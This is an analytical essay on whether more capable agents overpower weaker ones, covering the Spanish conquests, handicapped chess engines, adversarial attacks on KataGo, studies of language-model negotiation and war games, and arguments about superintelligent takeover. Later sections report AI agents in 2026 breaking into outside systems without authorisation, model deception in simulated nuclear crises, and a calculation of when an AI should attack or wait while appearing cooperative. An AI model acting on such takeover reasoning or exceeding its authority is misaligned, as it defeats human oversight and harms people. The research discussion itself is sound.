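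Hobbes's claim that the weakest person can kill the strongest is close to literally true in a small band. A poisoned arrow kills a strong man as surely as a weak one, and others can attack him while he sleeps. In a band of thirty people who see each other every day, he also can't secretly gather weapons or followers.

Boehm was mainly interested in societies where people behaved as equals, so his survey can show how those societies restrained bullies but not how often bullies succeeded elsewhere. They evidently succeeded often, because chiefs and kings eventually ruled most of the world's people. One likely reason is stored grain, which a chief can seize and use to pay armed followers.

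Able people can gain from their ability even where levelling works. In 2004, Eric Alden Smith reviewed evidence from five foraging societies and found that better hunters had more children or more surviving children. Their neighbours still stopped them from giving orders.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best-known examples of a small group defeating a far larger society. In "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover" (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used them to argue that a small force can sometimes take over a large region within a few years, even when its advantages in technology and cunning are not overwhelming. His third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized the ports that gave Portugal much of its power in the Indian Ocean.

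Two objections are that disease did most of the work and that local allies did most of the fighting.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 on landing in 1519 | 168 when he captured the emperor in 1532 | About 1,000 at Malacca in 1511 |
| Disease | Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520 | An epidemic may have killed the previous emperor | No comparable help |
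| Local allies and divisions | Tens of thousands of allied soldiers | A civil war had just ended, and several peoples joined the Spanish | A local privateer helped him take Goa |
| What they gained | The Aztec empire | Most of the Inca empire | Ports and control over some sea routes |

Disease mattered a great deal in Mexico. In June 1520, before smallpox reached the capital, the Aztecs drove Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men. By the time he returned to besiege the city in 1521, the epidemic had killed the new emperor and many of the defenders. But disease can't explain Afonso's victories, since the peoples of the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. Afonso also gained less than Cortés. The Portuguese held harbours and taxed ships, while the large states inland remained independent.

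Local allies were important in all three places, especially in Mexico. After his defeat in 1520, Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Aztec envoys proposed that the two states join forces to destroy the Spanish. One Tlaxcalan commander was in favour, but the other leaders refused. Together the two states could almost certainly have killed every Spaniard in the country, but Tlaxcala had good reason to fear the Aztecs and less idea of what Spain would become. Kaufman and colleagues describe how Tlaxcala, by helping to defeat the Aztecs, made way for Spain to become the new dominant power.

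The coalition failed partly because Cortés worked to keep his opponents apart. While staying with the Totonacs, who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs, he encouraged them to arrest the emperor's tax collectors. He then secretly freed two of the prisoners and sent them home with assurances of his friendship. The Totonacs now needed his protection, and the emperor had reason to think him harmless. Hatred of Aztec rule predated Cortés, but he discovered it quickly with the help of Malintzin, an enslaved woman who translated for him, and used it skillfully.

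How much these conquests suggest about a more intelligent agent depends on how much the conquerors' skill mattered compared with local divisions. If the Aztecs' enemies would have joined almost any strong newcomer, Cortés was mainly lucky in where he landed. If his skill was decisive, a more skilful agent might repeat the feat where the divisions were less obvious. Both probably mattered, because Cortés could not have raised so large an army without these divisions, and other Spaniards in Mexico might have wasted the opportunity.

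Pizarro relied less on allies at the start. He invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca, where hidden Spanish horsemen and gunners attacked the emperor's mostly unarmed attendants and took him prisoner. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby, but it gave the Incas little protection because so much depended on him, and his commanders took no effective action while he was a hostage.

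Kokotajlo chose three successes, which show that such a takeover can happen but not that it is likely. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led a Spanish expedition of about 300 men into Florida. They had many of the same advantages over the people they met, but only four are known to have reached Mexico, eight years later.

### Advantages that rivals could copy

In most of these cases, a lead in technology shrank once rivals had time to study the technology. Chinese forces defeated Portuguese ships in the early 1520s, captured some of their cannon and were soon making their own. By 1536 Inca fighters were using captured Spanish weapons, and their leader Manco rode a captured horse. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europeans and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested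 its own bomb in 1949.

Copying a stronger group's methods doesn't help if it comes too late. Cortés took the Aztec capital about two years after he landed, and Pizarro captured Atahualpa within hours of their first meeting. Manco's rebellion came four years after Atahualpa's capture, when the Spanish already held the main cities and had many local allies.

Both sides in all of these conflicts were human, and nothing suggests that the winners were naturally more intelligent. They differed in numbers, weapons, immunity to disease and knowledge of the wider world, so the record is far better evidence about differences in strength than about differences in intelligence. History has no example of people fighting an opponent whose weapons they could capture but never understand. A Chinese gunsmith who had never seen a Portuguese cannon, for example, could take one apart, work out how it was made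 and cast another.

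## Experiments and incidents with AI systems

Chess engines are a clearer case of superior ability than Cortés, who was probably no more intelligent by nature than the people he defeated. People have had no realistic chance in even matches against the top engines for about twenty years, so a player who wants a real contest removes some of the engine's pieces before the game. The results measure how much extra material makes up for a very large difference in skill.

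### Chess engines that start without a piece

Volunteers have trained versions of the free engine Leela Chess Zero to play with a handicap. Larry Kaufman, a chess grandmaster, runs them on his home computers and lets people play them online. The table shows some of their results against strong players. A draw counts as half a point for each side.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Opponent's time | Leela's points | Opponent's points |
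|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 | 2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 | 14.5 |
| A rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 | 9 |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 | 20 |
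| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Even less ("bullet" chess) | Drawn match | Drawn match |

Hikaru Nakamura is one of the best fast chess players in the world. Against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without a knight, he won the first of 16 games and lost 13 of the other 15. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, called this much better than other top grandmasters had managed. Nakamura also lost a 14-game match in which Leela started without a rook, moving first in eight of the games. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose.

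Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the public challenge that Xiong won. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the speed in the table, and only Xiong succeeded. The runner-up scored 25 points to Leela's 32. Leela often blocked the position, so its opponents couldn't see how to win without giving back some of their extra material.

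People do much better when they have longer to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that players with an average rating of 2166 scored 29% against Leela at rook odds when they had 90 minutes each. Grandmasters with an average rating of 2714 scored 25% at the same handicap in games of about three minutes. The tournament report estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 rating points, a gap at which the better player would normally score 97%. It also estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2400 would be level with Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would be level at knight odds.

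Grandmaster Awonder Liang's results at knight odds show the same effect. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that he lost six and drew four of his ten three-minute games. He won one and drew three of his other four games.

A perfect player with an extra rook would almost certainly win every time. If so, the minimax value of the game is a loss for Leela, and every point it scores comes from a human mistake. The mistakes can be small. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90%.

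Leela also has to choose moves based on the mistakes people make. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman explains that searching further ahead can make it play worse at a handicap. The longer search shows that every move loses against good play, so Leela picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine. With a shorter search, it tries moves that a person is likely to answer badly. Kaufman therefore limited it to 800 positions a move at queen odds and 20,000 to 30,000 at knight odds. Flora faced the same problem in the guessing game, where she missed the prize because she reasoned too many steps beyond her opponents.

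The handicap needed to make a game between a person and the best chess engine even has grown. Ten years earlier, the best engine was roughly level with ordinary grandmasters at knight odds in fast games. Leela improved greatly once volunteers trained networks specifically for handicap games, so a measurement of how much material offsets skill can soon be out of date. A large enough handicap can still offset Leela's skill. In fast games at queen odds, a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even, and players at that level are far weaker than the best humans and weaker still than Leela.

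Chess leaves out the quickest ways to make up for a shortage of material. Leela can't buy more pieces, recruit its opponent's pieces or make several moves before its opponent starts. The results are therefore a good measure of how far skill goes when an agent has to accept the rules and the starting position, but they provide little evidence about an agent that can acquire more resources.

### How weak Go programs beat KataGo

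An opponent with no extra material can also beat a much better player by finding a blind spot. In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any person. They trained it with less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it.

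The program got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In "Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers, and the other used a different type of neural network. These defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the version with the extra positions and about four in five against each of the others. Most of these attackers had found new ways to use the same ring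 trick.

So even an enormous lead in average skill doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe from weaker ones. But the attackers could study their opponent's strategy before choosing their own, an advantage that Ismail's theorem also gives to its human player. Wang's program could play as many practice games as it needed against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and could check how that copy would evaluate a position. An agent that kept its plans secret, or stopped playing after a few strange defeats, would be much harder to beat in this way. The attackers in the 2024 tests were also always the last to adapt, since KataGo had no chance to train against them before the test games.

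### Who gains when AI systems negotiate

In negotiation, the less intelligent side can refuse to deal, an option that a chess player doesn't have. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over real cars, houses and electronic devices. Both sides knew the retail price. The seller also knew an estimate of the wholesale price, and the buyer had a budget.

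More capable models generally got better deals. In one family of models that differed mainly in size, the larger ones bought for less and sold for more. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest model. It did this by balancing the profit on each sale against the number of sales. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale, but its buyers could walk away, and it closed too few deals to match GPT-4.1's total profit.

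The choice of seller affected the discount more than the choice of buyer did. When GPT-3.5 was buying, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points, depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the discount varied by only 2.6 points between buyers. GPT-3.5 may have given way to weak and strong buyers alike, which left the strong ones little more to gain. Also, only the seller knew the wholesale price, so even a clever buyer had to guess how low the seller could go.

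Buyers with smaller budgets got larger discounts on the same products, much as Schelling's house buyer gained by making himself unable to pay more. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to buyers with large budgets settling too readily, despite instructions to get the lowest price they could.

These negotiations were mostly about price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) instead studied a contract that set both the quantity of goods and the payment, so better negotiators could also increase the total gain. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

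More capable models were better at finding valuable deals. The strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible gains before losses from delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. The main risk to an agent was therefore its own mistakes, which a simple calculation could have prevented. Liang and Xu recommend a program that checks whether each contract is profitable before anyone accepts it. Like the buyer who refuses to pay £5,100 for the van, a weaker negotiator with such a check can't end up worse off than with no deal.

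Capability was a much poorer predictor of how the two sides divided the gains. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Among models from the same company, the more capable model tended to get more. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% against a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% against the same seller. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's best model was highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against other companies' models, while Google's best kept 48%. A model's share depended on which model it faced and whether it was buying or selling, which is why Liang and Xu call bargaining power relational.

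The loss from delay had a much larger effect. Each prompt stated how much value each side would lose by taking another round to agree. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that came from the factors Liang and Xu deliberately changed. Capability, the level of demand and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%. An agent that loses less by waiting thus has an advantage that a more intelligent opponent may be unable to overcome.

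A strong bargaining position helps an agent only if the agent uses it. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house with copies of themselves. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Shah and colleagues then strengthened or weakened one or both sides by changing the other offers available and how urgently each side needed a deal.

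These differences had little effect on the prices the models reached. When given full information about the house, three of the four models reached the same median price whether the seller was strong or weak. The fourth model's price was about $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when it was weak, although one would expect a strong seller to get more. In the version without such advantages, human negotiators usually settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits, while the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

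Shah and colleagues concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, which is too few to establish this, and Zhu and colleagues found the opposite across a much wider range. Each model in Shah and colleagues' experiment faced its own copy, so the experiment can't show what would happen if only one side understood its advantage. It does show that a model can be good at conversation without being good at using power, and an agent that ignores its own leverage will get less than its opponents expected to concede.

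### A market where some people had better agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 employees of the AI company let its models trade their belongings for them in December 2025. A model interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell, and another then negotiated without asking for approval. Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, all the agents were Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

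Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in a market where the average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Instructing an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

People with the weaker agent barely noticed their loss. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to those made by Haiku. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. People who don't notice a small loss won't complain or look for a better agent, so an intelligent trader may be able to take a little from each of many people without opposition.

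After the trial ended, employees exchanged goods according to one of the markets in which everyone had Opus, so nobody paid a price that unequal agents had negotiated. They were also colleagues trading ping-pong balls and old bicycles, and some had asked their agents to be nice. With more money at stake, people might check prices more carefully, but the stronger agents might also have more to gain from deception.

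### Sharing a limited resource

Unlike negotiators, who can respond to each other's offers, cars that need to charge may have to choose a station without knowing what the others will do. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a similar problem with seven small language models and a resource that between one and six of them could use at once.

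In each round, every model read how many agents had recently tried to use the resource and predicted the next number. Software turned this prediction into a probability that the agent would try. An agent scored a point if it tried and there was enough room, or if it did not try and too many others did. Otherwise it lost a point.

Johnson compared five kinds of group. In the simplest, identical agents tried for the resource at random. In the others, the agents could learn from their results, run different models or do both, and in the most elaborate they also formed what he calls tribes. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest group overloaded it least. When it could serve more than about 60% of them, the most sophisticated groups hardly overloaded it at all. The point at which the simplest group lost its advantage was still near half in groups of 11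 and 15 agents.

This comparison favours the simplest agents. Each tries with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so if there is room for two out of seven, it tries two times in seven. The other agents never learn the capacity or the number of agents, so the simple group's success under scarcity may come partly from having better information.

Overload also measures how well the group did, and one clever member can do well in a group that does badly. Johnson reports results for individuals, but he groups them by whether they tended to follow their model's prediction or do the opposite, which isn't a measure of ability. When the resource had room for only one agent, followers in the groups with tribes won 84.2% of rounds, while the resource overloaded in 91.5%. Only in the other 8.5% could an agent win by using the resource, so at least about nine in ten of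 the followers' wins came from holding back, and they got very little of the resource despite scoring well.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested larger models in groups of three or four and told them the capacity and the number of agents. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller ones. Agents that chose at random with the right probability would have overloaded it in about 26% to 31%. But the larger and smaller models didn't always play under the same conditions, so size may not explain the whole difference. Mori and Johnson think the models did badly because they reasoned alike, and so tried and held back at the same times.

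A later experiment separated the effect of similar reasoning from the effect of not knowing what was available. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each to run on either of two servers. One server failed and then recovered, but the official report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents with unfinished jobs learned that a job had just succeeded on the recovered server, and then had one last chance to choose a server. The recovered server could complete six jobs, and the other could complete two.

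None of the five models used all this capacity. Four sent nearly every job to the recovered server, so about six jobs succeeded and the smaller server stood idle. The fifth, from Google, sent too many jobs to the smaller server and completed an average of 4.9. If each agent had chosen at random, with about a 74% chance of picking the recovered server, the agents would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

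An agent that predicted this herding could have gained from it. An agent that followed the other eight to the recovered server had a two-thirds chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed at the smaller, idle server. A second agent could also have gained by switching, but a third would have done worse because the smaller server could complete only two jobs. Intelligence is useful here when few others have it, much as Mohlin's two-step thinkers do well only while they are rare.

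Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. When the agents in a group had different numbers, OpenAI's model Sol completed 7.3 jobs instead of 6.0, and Google's model completed 7.3 instead of 5.0. When all nine agents had the same number, Sol did worse than with no number. The numbers barely changed the choices of two other models. Agents can therefore fail to get available resources because their choices are too similar, even when nobody opposes them and each has correct information.

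### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how AI systems respond to threats by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

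Threats usually failed to deter the other side, which escalated more often than it complied. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly believable. Both sides used nuclear alerts or threats in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions.

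Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and in two other games random accidents in the simulation turned GPT-5.2's less extreme choice into all-out war.

The models were fairly good at predicting one another, but a clever opponent could exploit those predictions. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had threatened, and Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 would again avoid nuclear weapons. On the next turn, just before the deadline, GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident then escalated to an all-out one. Claude instead built trust by usually doing what it announced when the stakes were low, then went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved.

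No model had an advantage that held both with and without a deadline, so being good at reading an opponent in one situation evidently didn't guarantee success in another. Claude won all six of its games against the other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

These games are weak evidence about how AI systems would respond to real threats. A model that starts a simulated nuclear war loses only the game, and because each game had to have a winner, the models may have treated conceding as losing. Payne's results are still a reason not to assume that an AI system values what a threat would destroy, even if it can discuss deterrence as fluently as a strategist.

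### Agents that exceeded their authorisation

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during tests or training, including breaking into the computer systems of outside organisations. The companies then contained the agents, tightened their access, and paused some evaluations and some training. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned public release of a new model. These measures limited what the agents could do next, but they came after the break-ins. The agents' instructions, the barriers around them and any prospect of such a response had not prevented the incidents. Earlier barriers may have prevented others that nobody has counted. The later restrictions worked because people found out what had happened and still controlled the computers the agents ran on.

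## Arguments about superintelligent AI

Such restrictions might not contain a superintelligent AI, meaning one that far outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. Nobody has observed such a system in conflict with people, so both sides of the debate must rely on argument. They disagree mainly about a few premises.

### Bostrom's decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first superintelligent system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. The argument that it would then take what others have needs three premises:

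1. The system could achieve its goals better with resources that others hold.
2. It could take those resources at little cost and with little risk.
3. It does not care enough about the others, or about how it gets the resources, to hold back.

Competition, resistance and retaliation bear on the second premise because they increase what an agent loses by taking resources or reduce its chance of success. Bostrom supports this premise by considering how far ahead the leading project would be and how quickly its system would improve. If the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival, its system is 1.4 times as capable as the rival's when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. In past technology races, such as the one for the atomic bomb, the runner-up was typically months or years behind, so Bostrom thought that a fast enough takeoff would probably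 leave one project far ahead of the others.

Bostrom also argued that a system too weak to win has reason to behave well until it is strong enough, because it would avoid opposition in the meantime. He called the later change in its behavior the "treacherous turn".

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose, and that almost any such goal, pursued by a superintelligent system, would lead to human extinction. They don't claim to know how the system would defeat humanity, but they are confident that it would. They compare humanity to an army from 1825, which couldn't have guessed how a modern army would beat it but would still have lost.

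That comparison assumes the system already has the equivalent of a modern army. A system that designs a better weapon in an hour may still need months to build it, and some experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter. In the meantime, the system may need people to supply parts and electricity. Even the chess engine Leela can lose its advantage over a much weaker player when it starts without a queen. The premise therefore depends on how quickly a system could turn intelligence into other kinds of strength, and whether people would notice before it had finished.

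### When an agent leaves others' resources alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used their model to work out when an agent that could take everything would still leave a region alone, assuming it didn't care what happened there. They proved that every best plan takes something from the region if two conditions hold. First, the agent can get back whatever it spends there, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy used to make it. Second, the resources it gains let it do better elsewhere than it could without them.

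They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, each starting as 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in the region where people live, which it ignores. If the other regions have enough 0s to use the energy on, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the people's region, or all but one.

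Benson-Tilsen and Soares also proved that an agent that cares a little about the region will still strip it if the agent gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose by ruining the region. If it cares about the region more than that, it may still rearrange the region to suit itself. In the toy universe, it turns the bits it doesn't burn into 1s, even if people would prefer a mixture of 0s and 1s.

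A superintelligent system that can mine the asteroids can also mine the Earth. This counts against the argument that such a system would not need our resources because space has so many. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. Anyone who claims that a system would leave these resources alone would have to show that taking them would use more resources than the system would gain.

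In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky estimated that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compared asking a superintelligent system for that light with asking a man who has $170 billion for $77. The fact that the man could easily afford it is no reason to expect him to hand it over. But very little concern might be enough, since a billionaire who cared even slightly about a stranger's survival would probably give $77 to save him.

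None of this shows that an agent would lose little by taking people's resources, because the regions in the model can't fight back. However, one could add the expected damage from a war to the agent's losses.

### How goals change the odds an agent needs

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered an AI system that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such a system is less likely to succeed if it attacks, and also has less reason to attack. Its choice depends on how it values cooperation compared with victory and defeat.

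Suppose a system gets all the world's resources if it attacks and wins, nothing if it attacks and loses, and 0.1% of them if it cooperates. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 0.1%. But if 0.1% of the resources gives it 90% of the satisfaction it would get from all of them, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 90%.

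The table also includes an agent between these two, which values resources by their square root, so four times as much is only twice as good. For the easily satisfied agent, each additional 0.1% of the world's resources closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap to complete satisfaction.

| Share it gets by cooperating | Proportional agent attacks above | Square-root agent attacks above | Easily satisfied agent attacks above |
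|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 90% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | Almost 100% |

All three agents could be equally intelligent and strong. People can make an easily satisfied agent very reluctant to fight by offering it one part in five hundred. An agent that values resources in proportion to its share would turn down a tenth of everything and attack if it had an 11% chance of winning. Shulman suggested that, if nobody can make AI systems reliably safe, developers should at least try to build ones that a small share of resources would satisfy. He also suggested credibly committing to treat potentially dangerous systems better, so that they have less to gain from fighting.

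*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) lists other conditions an AI system must meet before it could rationally try to take over the world. It must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must consider taking over. It must also care about outcomes in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. A system that only wants to fetch coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

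Its incentives must then favour the attempt. Let S be the value it places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. It should try if its chance of success is above

(B − F)/(S − F)

In the example, S is 1 and F is 0, so the threshold equals B. Carlsmith points out that an agent may also dislike what it would have to do to win. If this dislike reduces the value of winning by a fifth, the proportional agent's threshold rises only from 0.1% to 0.125%. The easily satisfied agent, however, will never attack, because even certain victory is worth only 0.8 to it, less than the 0.9 it gets from peace.

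Failure could also be worse than having nothing. If the proportional agent thought losing was as bad as winning was good, F would be −1 and it would need a chance of success just above 50%. But this requires a punishment that the agent cares about, and an agent that cares only about how many paperclips there are can't do worse than having none.

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover depends heavily on the assumption that winning would be very easy and that many different methods would work. Bostrom imagined an AI system that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so it can keep checking that it has. That makes sense only if the system gives up almost nothing by taking over. A system that would have to wreck the world to conquer it, or lose something else it values in the process, might prefer not to keep checking. The reply that a powerful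 enough system could win without any such loss assumes even more extreme power.

Someone using the calculation may also mistake waiting for cooperation. Suppose a proportional agent has a 40% chance of winning now and expects a 90% chance next year. It should wait if it has more than a 44% chance of surviving until then with its goals intact. During that year, nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it was waiting or content to cooperate.

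### Would it want that much?

The table takes an agent's goals as given. Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown that AI systems are likely to have goals that would lead them to disempower humanity. An AI system that cared slightly too much about green tea would fall short of what people want, but to be catastrophic, it would have to give far too little weight to people's loss of power, or value something else enough to outweigh that loss.

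His main target is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Suppose an agent can either enter a room that leads to several places or let someone switch it off, which leaves it in one state forever. The theorems show that, for any list of values, one per state, at least as many ways of assigning the values to the states favour entering the room as favour being switched off. Turner and colleagues concluded that capable agents would tend to resist being switched off, and conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

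Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favours going there over entering the room. Telling an AI system about Dreamland would then be enough to make it safe. If that seems absurd, it is because a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, in which case the number of options an agent has is a poor guide to what it will do.

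This is a good objection to counting arguments, but it doesn't affect an argument that begins with a particular open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that developers have strong incentives to give AI systems such goals, and that huge amounts of power would serve many of these goals better than moderate amounts.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It said no and gave good moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that capable systems are less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. But a system may be able to identify the right action without being motivated to take it. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

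### Hiding behind hard problems

Weaker agents may be able to protect themselves without defeating a stronger one. Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, suggested that some weaker agents could coexist with stronger ones because posing a hard problem is easier than solving it. Each side could make itself so complicated that its opponents would have to waste resources trying to understand it. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought the waste would give both sides a reason to agree to peace.

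Codes show why this might work. If the only way to break a code is to guess, adding a digit takes its owner almost no effort but gives the attacker ten times as many numbers to try. An attacker that could try a trillion numbers a second would need about three years to try every 20-digit number, and more than 300,000 years for 25 digits. Three more digits would offset the advantage of a machine a thousand times faster.

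Omohundro's suggestion assumes that P is not equal to NP, an unproven conjecture that most computer scientists believe. If the conjecture is true, there are problems whose answers a computer can check quickly but, in the hardest cases, can't find quickly. Even then, a particular code might be easy to break. A hard problem also protects only things that an attacker can't get without solving it. A burglar who can't open a safe may carry it away or threaten someone who knows the combination. Farmland and power stations are even harder to protect in this way, because an attacker can take them without working out any secret.

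### Bees, plankton and horses

Another argument for optimism compares AI with other species. Animals with conflicting interests usually don't wipe each other out. Some benefit each other, as bees and people do. Others avoid each other, and most, like people and plankton, hardly interact. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI system to destroy people, but also easier to cooperate with them or get what it wants elsewhere. According to this argument, mutual benefit, avoidance or little interaction should remain the most likely outcomes.

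Most species have survived alongside people, but this is weak evidence about what happens to species whose resources people want. Suppose there are 1,000 species, of which 950 live in the deep sea and 50 in a forest that someone clears for farming. If all the deep-sea species and ten of the forest species survive, 96% of all the species have survived, but 80% of the forest species have died out. If a superintelligent system had uses for land, energy and metals, people would be in the same position as the forest species.

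Habitat loss also shows that indifference is not always safe, since farmers who clear a forest can harm the animals in it without being hostile to them. In 2019, IPBES, an international body that assesses evidence on biodiversity, estimated that around a million species were at risk of extinction, and found that changes in land use had done more damage to nature on land than any other cause.

Greater capability may change the balance between destroying rivals and avoiding them. The threat of retaliation is one reason to avoid a rival, but it deters an agent less as its capability advantage grows. An agent can also find new resources without giving up the old ones, just as people drill for oil at sea and still farm the land.

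People's relationship with bees is a better analogy for optimism about AI, because people need bees to pollinate crops. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines how long such a relationship could last between people and AI. It uses a bargaining model with one AI system, or a group acting as one, that cares only about its own output. In the model, people have to end up at least as well off as they were before AI.

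Suppose AI makes everything people own ten times as productive, so in the model they need only a tenth of the world's resources to be as well off as before. If the AI system could produce 85% as much without them, their help accounts for 15% of its output, and it could let them have up to 15% of the resources and still gain. If it could produce 95% as much alone, it would give up at most 5%, which is less than people need. Making the AI system more productive doesn't change the share it would give up, because its output rises by the same factor with and without their help.

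Even while the AI system needs people, they might accept a deal that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed. They might do so if refusing meant that the AI system would outbid them for land and energy.

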